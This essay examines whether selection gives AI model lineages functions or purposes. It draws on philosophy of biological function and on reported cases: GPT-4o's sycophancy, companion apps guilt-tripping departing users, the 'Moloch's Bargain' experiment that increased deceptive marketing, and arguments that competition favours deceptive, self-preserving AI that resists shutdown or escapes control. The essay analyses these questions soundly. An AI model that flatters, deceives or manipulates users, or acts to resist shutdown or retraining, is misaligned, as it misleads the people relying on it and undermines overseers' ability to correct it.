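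Teaching was the only method that Hintze tried with a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million weights and is tiny by commercial standards. The parent generated text, and a child with random weights learned to match the parent's predictions. After two billion tokens, the child reproduced the program well but recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. This took about two days on a rented professional chip or three on a consumer graphics card. Training on ten billion tokens would produce a better child but take between 10 and 16 days. At that rate, a single consumer card would need roughly four and a half years to produce 100 of them. Larger models would need far more computing, and Hintze expects each generation to lose more of the original's knowledge.

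Developers get more from teaching because they usually start with a student model that has already had its basic training. Hintze's untested method would have a similar advantage, because a model would copy its weights, which takes little compute and loses nothing, and then fine-tune the copy on a text it had inherited and changed. Developers already do much of this when they fine-tune a model on an edited version of an earlier training set, but they choose the text and decide which results to keep.

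## Can a history of being selected give a lineage purposes?

Zebras have stripes because stripes keep biting flies away. This seems to get cause and effect the wrong way round, since a zebra must have stripes before they can deter any flies. In the 1980s the philosophers Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan developed what is now called the selected-effects theory of function, which makes sense of such explanations. In the past, striped zebras suffered fewer bites and left more offspring, which is part of why zebras have stripes today. On this theory, a trait's function is whatever it did in the past that led selection to favour it.

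The theory does not require self-maintenance. A lineage that failed every enactivist test could still have traits with functions, provided people had kept or copied its models because of those traits. The theory also allows a trait to have a function it cannot perform. The philosopher Justin Garson explains that a trait's function depends on its history, whereas its ability to perform that function depends on its present condition. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood, which is why doctors can say that it has failed.

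### Kept but not copied

Millikan and Neander confined functions to things that reproduce or are copied. This leaves out a model like Claude Opus 3, whose popularity kept it available without giving it successors. *A generalized selected effects theory of function* (Garson 2016) drops this requirement. A trait can gain a function by helping its bearer last longer than others, even if the bearer never reproduces. Nerve cells are one of Garson's examples. They don't reproduce, but some outlast their neighbours because of their shape or connections. Another example is a baby who learns that a piercing cry brings its father more reliably than a soft one. The piercing cry then has the function of bringing him. By the same reasoning, the traits that won people over to Claude Opus 3 now have the function of winning people over.

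If a history of being selected is enough to give something functions, almost anything will have them. Soft rocks on a beach wear away and hard ones remain, but nobody thinks that a rock's hardness is for resisting the waves. Garson first replied that selection needs a population whose members affect one another's chances, and scattered rocks don't. Critics then pointed to rocks in a tumbling machine, which grind one another down. Garson's revised definition requires the members to be of the same type and to use common resources, so that one member's use helps or hinders another's. Rocks in a tumbler have no such resource, but commercial models compete for customers and for space on their developers' servers.

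Garson also reports a more basic criticism from the philosopher Brandon Conley, who thinks the extension is unnecessary. Millikan had already allowed for "derived" functions, which a thing gets from whatever produced it. For instance, a connection between nerve cells can derive its function from a brain mechanism whose function is to produce such connections. If Conley is right, a model's traits would presumably get their functions from the people who set up its training. In Garson's version, a trait can also gain a function from what happens to the model later.

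### A polite tone at three stages

A polite tone may help a model through training, release and sale, for a different reason each time.

| Stage | What the tone competes with | Why it survives | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Other ways of answering the same request | It earns high ratings | A rater finds the answer cold |
| Release | Other versions of the model | It satisfies the developer's testers | A tester finds the model rude |
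| Continued purchase | Rival models | It keeps customers | A customer leaves because of the tone |

Training is the stage most like the baby's cry. The model produces several answers to a request, people or another model rate them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make answers like the highly rated ones more probable. The probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one, so making some answers more probable makes others less probable.

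At release, the developer chooses between whole models. A single decision is a very short history of selection, so it is weak grounds for attributing a function. Developers' or customers' choices give a model's politeness a function only if that politeness helped cause those choices.

Customers' purchases may explain why polite models are common on the market, but a particular model is polite because of its training. Garson suspects that selection can similarly explain why stripes are common among zebras but not why a particular zebra has them, which depends on how that zebra developed.

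The functions a trait acquires in training and on the market can conflict. Suppose somebody shows a model a weak business plan and it replies with warm praise. A rater who spends a minute on the answer may give it high marks, but a customer who follows the advice may cancel the subscription when the business fails. The praise then serves its training function but not its market function. Garson accepts that such conflicts happen. The brain's reward system, for example, evolved to pursue things like food and sex, but through a person's own experience it can acquire the function of pursuing cocaine instead. His definition doesn't rank one function above the other, so we can't use it to decide which is the polite tone's real purpose.

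### Functions and their owners

Selection can produce functions that are not simply the developer's intentions. Garson holds that a trait's function depends on its history of selection and not on what anybody now wants, even if minds did the selecting. Suppose that, by an accident of training, a model ends its answers with a friendly remark. If customers stay because of the remark, it has a function that nobody assigned, even if nobody at the company has noticed it.

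This still doesn't give the lineage a purpose, because the function belongs to the remark. Moosavi points out in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests* that eyes are for seeing, but the person benefits from seeing, not the eyes. She also discusses the philosopher John Basl, who thinks an organism has an end only if selection favoured that end at the level of whole organisms. By the same standard, a lineage would have an end only if some lineages had outlasted others because of something the lineages themselves did.

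Garson's extension helps here because it doesn't require whole lineages to reproduce. Dussault and Bouchard (2025), in *Generalized Selected Effects Functions and Ecology*, find that it also avoids some of the objections to applying the older theory to ecology. But there are few commercial lineages, they have existed for only a few years, and their survival depends heavily on their developers' finances. It would be hard to show that a lineage had lasted because of its own traits rather than because its developer had more money.

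### What maize has that a model lacks

A thing can have ends of its own even if humans selected it. Farmers in Mexico began to domesticate maize from a wild grass, teosinte, about 9,000 years ago. Teosinte's ripe seeds break off and scatter, each in a hard case. Maize kernels are bare and stay on the cob, which makes them easy to harvest but means that maize hardly spreads without people. On the selected-effects theory, the function of the kernels' staying on the cob is to get people to harvest and replant them, much as the function of an AI model's polite tone is to get people to keep choosing it.

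But drought is bad for a maize plant whether or not anyone wants it to live. Maize that comes up unplanted in a soya field is a weed to the farmer, but it still needs water. Moosavi makes a similar point about Merino sheep. People bred them for their long wool, so the wool has the function of providing textiles, but the sheep's heart and legs have functions that don't depend on human interests.

A selectionist would explain this by saying that plants had roots and leaves long before there were farmers, so natural selection gave those parts functions that don't depend on what humans want. An enactivist would say instead that the plant needs water because it has a metabolism to keep going. Living maize has both a history of selection and a metabolism, so we need cases that have only one of them.

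A kernel that has died in a museum drawer has the same ancestry as a living one, so its parts still have functions in the selectionist's sense, as a stopped heart does. The curator may want to keep it dry for the museum's sake, but nothing can now be good or bad for the kernel itself.

The opposite case, a living thing with no history of selection, has to be imaginary. If chance assembled a plant identical to a maize plant, molecule for molecule, it would have no ancestors, so on the selected-effects theory its roots would not be for anything. It would still wilt without water. A selectionist could deny that drought would be bad for it, but the main reason to do so would be to protect the theory.

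These cases suggest that maize has something at stake because of its metabolism, while selection explains its particular parts and needs. A commercial model, like maize, has a history of human choice, but that history is not what makes drought bad for maize.

### Does a knife have a good of its own?

Basl and his fellow philosopher Ronald Sandler have an argument that would give AI models a good of their own much more easily. They start with organisms that have no feelings. Moosavi reconstructs Basl's version of the argument in two steps:

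- An organism's parts have functions because of what selection favoured in its ancestors, so the organism is directed towards ends.
- Reaching its ends is good for the organism, and failing to reach them is bad for it.

A history of selection explains how rain can be good for a tree, even though the tree wants nothing. But a knife's parts also have such a history, because people give knives curved blades for what curved blades do. If the argument works for trees, it also implies that things can be good for a knife.

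The same argument would apply to Claude. Losing customers might be bad for Claude in roughly the sense that a dishwasher is bad for a good knife. Basl accepts that artefacts have interests but denies that these interests matter morally. In his thought experiment, the last woman on Earth does nothing wrong if she destroys her machines before she dies. Moosavi objects that the thought experiment doesn't show whether the machines have unimportant interests or no interests at all.

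A review of Basl's 2019 book, *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, describes his dilemma for biocentrists, who believe that all living things matter morally. Basl thinks that biocentrists have no other source for a tree's good if they reject selection history. If they accept it, they must also accept that many things matter morally that nobody wants to include.

One response is that only natural selection counts, as the philosopher Gary Varner holds. But biologists can now design organisms much as engineers design machines, and it seems arbitrary to deny that acid would harm a designed bacterium. Natural selection may not be enough either. Moosavi cites Mark Bedau's argument that the crystals that form clay can meet the conditions for natural selection, though we don't think things go well or badly for a crystal.

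The philosopher Paul Taylor argued that a machine's goals derive from ours. Basl and Sandler reply that a child's ambitions are still the child's own even if parents shaped them. Similarly, people breed sheep for their own use, but a broken leg is still bad for the sheep. Basl's *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology* calls the belief in a fundamental difference between organisms and artefacts a "central dogma" of environmental ethics, and says that artificial organisms force philosophers to reconsider it.

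Moosavi thinks Taylor was right but needed a different test. Moosavi's test is whether a thing's goals would still be goals if nobody else had any interest in them, regardless of who caused the thing to have them. Growing would still be a tree's goal if there were no people. A car can carry passengers, make noise and pollute the air, but carrying passengers is its purpose only because of our interests. Mossio and Bich (2017) similarly argue that an organism's own activity is directed towards an end, whereas artefacts are purposeful in a different sense.

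By Moosavi's test, commercial models are in the same category as cars. Claude writes code and also heats the room its servers are in, and without people there would be no reason to call the coding its purpose and the heat a side effect. Her argument assumes that whenever something has a function, somebody or something benefits. She admits that this assumption is controversial, and the argument won't persuade a reader who doubts that trees benefit from anything. But that reader has even less reason to think that Claude benefits from anything.

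### Can the past make anything matter now?

An enactivist would object to selectionists that a plant is wilting now, and its ancestors' success cannot make the wilting matter to it. The dead kernel supports this objection, since it has a complete history of selection but no longer has anything at stake.

Selectionists reply that present self-maintenance can't explain malfunction. If a heart's function is whatever it now does to keep the body going, a stopped heart has no function, so it can't malfunction. The enactivist can answer that the stopping is bad for the body, but so is a falling branch, and the branch has not malfunctioned. To say that the heart itself has gone wrong, we need a standard for hearts, and what hearts did in the past provides one.

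On the organisational account, the standard for a part comes from its role in a recurring pattern of self-maintenance. Moosavi relays a counterexample from Garson about panic disorder. One attack makes a person watch anxiously for signs of another and avoid the place where it happened, which leaves fewer chances to learn that the fear was mistaken. Both reactions help to keep the disorder going, but doctors regard the disorder as a dysfunction, and it would be perverse to say that the reactions are working properly.

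Enactivists can say that the person, unlike the disorder, has something to lose, but they then have to explain why the person is the one who counts. *On the naturalisation of teleology* (2021) argues that theories based on autonomy can't explain this because they cannot identify an ultimate beneficiary. It adds that self-organising systems tend to undermine the conditions they depend on, as a candle flame does by using up its wax.

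If a model trained to be polite starts insulting people, the selectionist can easily explain why this is a malfunction, but it is much harder to explain why it would be bad for the model. The enactivist at least has an answer, which is that it would be bad for the model if the model's own continued activity depended on being polite.

### Whose future is at stake?

Maarten Boudry tries to connect a history of selection with something at stake in the future. His *What Does AI Want?* (2026) replies to three researchers who had warned about "evolvable AI". He argues that deception requires a deceiver who stands to gain. A moth with deceptive markings doesn't know what it is doing, but its genes can be said to have interests, because how common they become depends on whether the markings work. He says interests require a feedback loop in which some things replicate more than others and the survival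 of "some cohesive agent" is at stake. Deployed language models, he says, have no such loop, so they only appear to deceive.

He goes too far when he says that a deployed model's future propagation doesn't depend at all on how well it deceives anyone. OpenAI restored GPT-4o to ChatGPT after users objected to losing it. If users are attached to a model partly because it gives them false reassurance, how long it stays in service depends partly on how well it misleads them. The developer might also train the next model on conversations that users liked, which would pass on the habit of false reassurance.

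Boudry could reply that restoring a model is not replicating it, but replication seems to be the wrong requirement. A mule has a future to lose even though mules are almost always sterile. Replication isn't sufficient either. Garson discusses an imaginary machine that copies any ball bearing that falls into one of its gaps. Smoother bearings fall in more often and so become more common, but a bearing has no interest in being smooth.

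Boudry's argument therefore depends mostly on the cohesive agent, and here he is more convincing. He cites the researcher Eric Drexler, who notes that a single AI "system" may consist of dozens of models that run briefly for particular tasks, with no lasting entity behind them. GPT-4o was one model, but the instances that charmed its users had ended long before OpenAI decided to restore it, and its weights could have stayed in storage whatever OpenAI decided. Boudry also says that language models want nothing because they would wait forever for a prompt, but this is weaker evidence because seeds also lie dormant.

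A model could really deceive people, not just appear to, even if it had no interests of its own. Suppose a company keeps whichever sales scripts bring in the most orders, and one of them contains a misleading sentence about refunds. If the sentence has survived because it misleads customers, then misleading them is its function, even if nobody at the company has noticed. This benefits the company rather than the script. Similarly, if a model were kept in use because its false reassurance kept people subscribed, it would have a deceptive trait that served its developer's interests.

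## Which traits do users and paying customers select for?

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered and falsely reassured users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when someone mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea "has potential". AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI and some of its employees have since described how users' reactions influenced both the training of the update and the decision to release it.

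### How flattery got into GPT-4o

When OpenAI rates a model's answers in training, it combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

The weight given to each signal can decide which answer wins. Suppose a user asks about a bad business idea, and the model writes an honest answer and a flattering one. The scores here are invented.

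| Answer | Main signal | User ratings | Total if ratings count for 10% | Total if ratings count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

If user ratings are given enough weight, the flattering answer wins even though nobody's opinion of either answer has changed. OpenAI believes the changes in its update had a similar effect, together weakening the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Besides using user ratings, the update changed how ChatGPT used its memory of the user and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

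Users also influenced which version OpenAI released. From the many versions its engineers had made, the company chose a handful that scored best for intelligence and safety, then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of a version known as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to flatter people and keep them talking. But OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the team had only its impressions to set against the favourable A/B results. OpenAI released HH and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

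The public reaction was very different. HH reached all users on Friday 25 April, complaints began right away, and OpenAI started withdrawing it the following Monday. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. People may enjoy a single flattering answer but get tired of a model that keeps flattering them. However, the rollback doesn't prove that most users had turned against HH, since the complaints came from the most vocal users and OpenAI decided within a few days.

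Returning GPT-4o to its previous version didn't get rid of the flattery. Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was one of them. OpenAI didn't want to go back further because the March update had made the model better at maths, science and coding. Some of the flattery may have survived because it came in the same weights as those improvements. Biologists call a similar effect hitchhiking, in which a harmful gene spreads because it sits close to a useful one on the same chromosome.

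GPT-4o owed much of its popularity to users' choices even before the thumbs-up signal. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* reports that ChatGPT showed people two answers and asked which they preferred, millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained the model on the results. Pre-release versions trained heavily on these choices didn't get much better at science or reasoning on OpenAI's internal tests, but the training greatly increased the number of daily users. Low (2025) reposted a passage from the article in which someone who worked on the model calls the increase a "wow" bump. An anonymous description is poor evidence of how large the increase was, but the contrast with the internal tests suggests that people came back for the model's manner more than its knowledge.

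### Warmth after GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 its default model. It was less inclined to validate whatever users believed. Platformer judged it clearly better at coding and other tasks, often faster, and apparently less likely to state falsehoods as fact. The launch still set off a large backlash, partly because OpenAI removed the older models at the same time, and OpenAI soon brought back GPT-4o.

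Commercial pressure then pushed OpenAI back towards the kind of feedback that had caused the trouble. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. In December Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. He wanted to pause side projects, such as the video generator Sora, for eight weeks (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), and called for "better use of user signals", according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. Unlike in April, OpenAI had by then promised to check for sycophancy before each release.

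According to Fortune (2026), only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users, or perhaps 100,000 people, were still using GPT-4o every day by February 2026. OpenAI withdrew the model from the app, but said it had taken account of the users who liked GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A small group of users may have influenced later models even though they couldn't keep GPT-4o in the app.

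### Do people go back to a flatterer?

HH differed from the other versions in many ways, so its success in the A/B test can't show how much flattery helped. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, isolated flattery in two experiments with 1,604 people. In the more realistic one, 800 people each discussed a quarrel from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the person's behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified.

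People who talked to the flattering version rated its answers 9 per cent higher for quality, trusted it 8 to 9 per cent more, and rated themselves 13 per cent more likely to use it again for similar questions. The conversation also left them 25 per cent more convinced that they had been in the right in the quarrel, and 10 per cent less willing to do things like apologise.

Participants called the flattering model objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one. This helps explain how flattery can spread even if no one wants to be flattered. People who ask for an honest opinion and get a compliment may believe the compliment is honest, and then go back for another opinion.

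In the version published in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) add an experiment with 801 people, in which the preference for flattering replies held whether participants thought a human or an AI had written them. Cheng and colleagues also report that eleven leading models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. We would expect this if users everywhere select for flattery, but also if developers had copied one another's training methods.

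The 13 per cent figure needs some caution. The comparison model in the live experiment was instructed to condemn what the person had done, so some participants may have been avoiding a harsh critic rather than seeking out a flatterer. Participants also stated their intentions after a single conversation, and nobody recorded whether they came back.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which reports five studies with 3,075 participants in total, includes a fairer comparison. In one study, participants talked to a flattering, neutral or challenging model every other day for three weeks, while a fourth group used no AI. The effect in the title could keep people using a model, because someone who finds friends more tiring to talk to has more reason to turn to an AI instead. But the researchers scheduled the conversations, so this study couldn't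 show how often people would have returned by choice.

Companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner, allow a more direct test, since researchers can see what users do after saying goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. In about two-fifths of them, the app replied with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. The researchers then tried the tactics on about 3,300 American adults. The most effective ones increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, mainly by provoking curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. They also made people more inclined to stop using the app.

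A plea not to leave here prolongs one conversation at the risk of losing a customer, though it may look like a model trying to keep itself running. We also don't know that selection produced the pleas, because an app's operator can instruct a model to make them. Developers can also refuse to supply such operators. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the companion app Replika used an OpenAI model until the two companies stopped working together, and that in 2021 OpenAI banned the use of its models for adult content.

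### Training a model to win customers

Few companies would let outsiders watch them train a model purely for sales, but researchers can train one themselves. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronic products, campaign statements for politicians, and social media posts about news stories.

For each product, politician or story, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people then chose between them. These were really another model, GPT-4o-mini, playing people with different biographies. El and Zou trained the writing model on the message that most of the audience preferred, together with the reasoning the model had written before it. In symbols, training reduces

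L = −E[log π(m* | a)]

where a is the description of the product, politician or story, m* is the winning message with its reasoning, and π is the probability that the model gives to writing it. E is the average over all the examples. Reducing L makes winning messages more probable.

A second method, which El and Zou call text feedback, also trains the model to predict the comments t that the twenty simulated people made about the two messages, m₁ and m₂:

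L′ = L − E[Σ log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂)]

A model trained in this way can learn what an audience liked about a message as well as which message it liked.

El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its original version on new products, politicians and stories, and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. These are some results for text feedback. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean training had made no difference.

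| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Harm | Share of messages before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
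| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour also became more common in both models. Across the two training methods, 18 of the 20 comparisons showed an increase in some kind of harmful content, although El and Zou had told the models to be truthful. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80.

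The figures in the paper's abstract make the results look neater than they are. The abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The paired figures for elections come from different models. The most striking figure, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, is an increase from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent in the table, and Llama's disinformation fell on the same task.

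Deception probably didn't win over many of the simulated customers either. After text feedback, the share of Llama's pitches that misrepresented the product rose by only 0.32 percentage points. Even if every one of those extra pitches had turned a certain loss into a win, they would explain only 0.32 points of the 5.93-point rise in its win rate. Unless GPT-4o missed most of the deception, customers mostly preferred the pitches for other reasons. With the simpler training method, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation rose from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent, but its sales hardly changed. Disinformation could have mattered more on social media, where it could explain at most about two-fifths of Qwen's gain.

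So the experiment supports the claim that training for success can make a model less honest more strongly than it supports the claim that audiences reward dishonesty. Livelier, more specific writing may appeal to audiences and also contain more invented details. Training the same models on randomly chosen messages would show whether the audience's choices mattered, or whether any further training of this kind makes a model less accurate.

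To check that the simulated audience was realistic, El and Zou showed real people 925 pairs of product descriptions from Llama before and after training. People chose the trained model's version 520 times, or 56.2 per cent of the time, close to the simulation's 55.9 per cent. This supports using the simulated audience to judge sales pitches, but people only said which description would make them more likely to buy. The simulated customers never found out whether a description was true, while a real customer whose watch case turns out not to be silicone may return it and avoid the seller in future. El and Zou point out that simulated buyers could also become realistic if people start letting AI assistants shop for them.

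### What businesses pay for

An operator can often spot a model's mistakes more easily than someone asking for relationship advice can. It can test the model on tasks whose answers it already knows, and broken code is easy to recognize. Operators can also easily compare cost and delay. Obedience matters too, because software that expects only a date will break if the model praises the user's question first.

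It is harder to show that these traits decide which models operators buy. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says that OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 after Anthropic gained ground in coding and among business customers. ChatGPT had also missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. Business customers evidently preferred something about Claude, but it could have been accuracy, price, or Anthropic's sales staff.

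Programmers' opinions of individual models are a little more informative. Interconnects wrote in its discussion of the GPT-4o episode that many programmers still considered Claude 3.7 worse than Claude 3.5 because 3.7 hallucinated and behaved oddly. This is anecdotal, but it fits the idea that people who use a model for work they can check care about reliability and won't accept a model just because it is newer.

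Consumers also care about speed and reliability. According to Newsday, Altman asked for improvements to ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation in his "code red" memo. Flattery can also sway companies, since the manager who chooses a model may enjoy hearing that the company's strategy is brilliant. But other people in the company have to use the model's work, and some of them will notice if it is bad.

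### Retraining or choice between finished models

Flattery is the trait with the best evidence behind it, and the evidence is stronger for retraining than for choice between finished models.

| Trait | Who favours it | Through retraining | Through choice between finished models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | ChatGPT users rating answers, and participants in experiments | Probably increased in GPT-4o | HH won its A/B test, but complaints led OpenAI to withdraw it |
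| Warmth | Users attached to GPT-4o | OpenAI says it took their views into account in later models | Helped to bring GPT-4o back for a while |
| Emotional appeals at goodbye | Companion-app users, in the short term | No clear evidence | Longer conversations, but users more inclined to quit |
| Misleading content | Simulated audiences, perhaps only indirectly | Increased in most of El and Zou's comparisons | Not tested |
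| Accuracy and reliability | Programmers and probably other business customers | Developers train for them deliberately | Likely, but sales figures don't show why customers switched |
| Low price | Operators | Developers can train models to use fewer tokens | Likely, for the same reason |

Retraining can respond to much finer differences than purchases can. ChatGPT's users compared pairs of answers millions of times a day, which is enough to favour a particular turn of phrase. An operator deciding whether to switch has to accept or reject a model as a whole, including its price. A model can pick up a habit from retraining that no customer would have paid for separately. Such a habit is also easier for the developer to correct, because the developer controls how much users' ratings count in training but not what customers buy.

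## Does selection favour models that try to keep themselves running?

Customers can keep a model in service without the model trying to stay in use, just as gardeners have kept tulips going for centuries because they like looking at them. A model has a self-preserving disposition if it acts as it does because this keeps it or its lineage running. We can test for this by imagining that a behaviour had no effect on the model's survival. If a model would still be just as friendly, its friendliness is not self-preserving. If it turns friendly only when somebody plans to replace it, and stops once the danger has passed, its friendliness probably is self-preserving.

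This difference remains under the selected-effects theory. On that theory, a model's warmth has the function of keeping customers if it has kept them in the past, but a trait can have such a function without responding to danger. For example, a zebra's stripes deter flies, but the zebra doesn't grow more stripes when flies gather.

### The campaign for GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it released GPT-5. Users protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o, which led OpenAI to restore the model for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI withdrew it from the app again about six months later, on 13 February 2026, and did not restore it despite further complaints.

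The model's conduct helped to cause the attachment, since people had grown fond of how it talked to them, including the flattery that OpenAI had tried to reduce that spring. But GPT-4o talked to people that way long before anyone moved to withdraw it. It probably helped some users write their protests, but it would also have helped them write a petition for a local library. Better evidence of a self-preserving disposition would be that it argued harder for itself than for the library, or that it raised its own retirement with users who hadn't mentioned it.

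The users' attachment is enough to explain the reprieve, without assuming that the model tried to keep itself running. When Coca-Cola changed its recipe in 1985, customers who preferred the old taste complained so much that the company brought the original drink back within three months.

A reprieve like this could still affect later models. Suppose a developer's models vary in how they talk about retirement, and users campaign hardest to keep the ones that sound afraid of it. If the developer kept or copied those models, fearful talk could spread, whether or not the models felt any fear.

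### Why competition might favour selfish agents

Samuel Butler predicted in 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, that machines would one day rule over people. Hendrycks (2023) gives the modern argument as a scenario in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Businesses hand decisions to AI agents because the agents are cheaper and more efficient than employees. At first people check the agents' work, but after months without finding a mistake they stop, to save time and money. Less scrupulous owners also set looser limits on what their agents may do. An agent told not to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught breaking it. The second agent does better whenever breaking the law is profitable, so other businesses copy it. Over many rounds, Hendrycks expects the most successful agents to be deceptive, power-seeking and inclined to keep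 themselves running.

Models might try to keep themselves running by persuading the people in charge that an off switch is a needless risk. They might also embed themselves so deeply in power grids, financial systems and users' private lives that switching them off would do too much damage. Some might take on human traits to win sympathy. The campaign for GPT-4o suggests that sympathy could keep a model running, at least for a few months.

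Hendrycks's scenario contains two reasons to expect self-preservation. The first is that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on, because otherwise it can't finish its work. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." AI researchers call this idea instrumental convergence, and it would apply even to the first agent ever built, before any selection. Boudry objects in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* that it rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are related. The second reason is Darwinian. Agents that keep running, or that get people to copy them, become more common whatever their goals.

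The Darwinian argument is weakest where it assumes that having more options gives an agent an advantage. Fewer limits let an agent make money in more ways, but they also raise the risk that its owner will be sued. A bank might pay extra for an agent that won't break the law even when nobody would find out. Hendrycks expects altruistic AIs to lose to less altruistic ones, but whether they do depends on what buyers want and how much of an AI's behaviour they can see.

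### Dogs, sheep and AI models

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI companies compete, but deny that this will make their products selfish. They think the outcome depends on who decides which variants reproduce. In Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry borrows a test from biology. An animal is domesticated if people control its breeding, and feral if it escapes their control. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most roam unsupervised. Dogs are a clearer case of domestication. Breeders select hard against aggression, and when a dog attacks a person, people usually put it down or at least don't let it breed. Breeders have also chosen to make some dogs, such as pit bulls, aggressive towards other animals.

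Fierce competition between breeders can produce gentle animals. Boudry and Friederich think that people may well select AI models for docility and obedience, and they compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy. Airlines compete hard, for example, but passengers don't favour airlines whose planes crash.

However, domestication doesn't remove self-preservation. A sheep that has never met a wolf still runs from a strange dog, because its wild ancestors needed to run and shepherds have only weakened the fear. AI models have no wild ancestors, so Boudry and Friederich's case is stronger than the comparison with animals suggests. Developers don't need to breed out a survival instinct if models never acquired one, but models do learn from the writing of people, who want to go on living.

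Boudry and Friederich also qualify their conclusion. They argue that if very capable AI systems went feral, reproducing and competing without human supervision, the survivors would resist reprogramming and shutdown, which would be a grave danger.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, two biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, argued in *Evolvable AI* that there is reason to worry. They call AI systems evolvable if their components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without anyone directing it. Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, is an example of an ecosystem. Boudry recounts in *Are the Brooms Multiplying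 Yet?* that evolution of this kind produces parasites, parasites of parasites, and deception. Nobody selected Tierra's programs for usefulness, so a type of program lasted only if it was good at copying itself.

Commercial AI is a breeder scenario for now, but Müller and colleagues find this less reassuring than Boudry and Friederich do. Farmers bred animals for traits such as coat colour and milk, which didn't affect whether people could control the animals, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which does affect control. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, selecting for intelligence will make AI systems more able and more likely to deceive people and escape their control.

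Ability and likelihood need separate arguments. Boudry points to chess programs, which developers have selected for skill for decades. The programs now beat every grandmaster and are no harder to control than before. They can only play chess, so they are weak evidence about an agent that can send emails and write code, but they do show that skill doesn't automatically bring a wish for power. Müller and colleagues offer a counterexample in the rabies virus, which manipulates the animals it infects without any intelligence. But the virus gained that ability through a very long history of blind selection, which no AI model has had.

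They also doubt that anyone controls the breeding once a model's weights are public. Even if the original developer selected for docility, a platform may prefer versions that hold people's attention or get past filters. Boudry replies that dogs and medieval crops also had thousands of breeders with different tastes, and that this variety makes it less likely that every lineage will end up selfish. He argues that a model bred to hold attention serves the people who bred it, as an addictive cigarette serves a tobacco company.

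Buyers of AI models may have very different tastes, but almost everybody who runs an AI agent wants one that doesn't give up halfway through a job. If that persistence tends to go with a reluctance to stop when told to, thousands of independent buyers could all be selecting for that reluctance.

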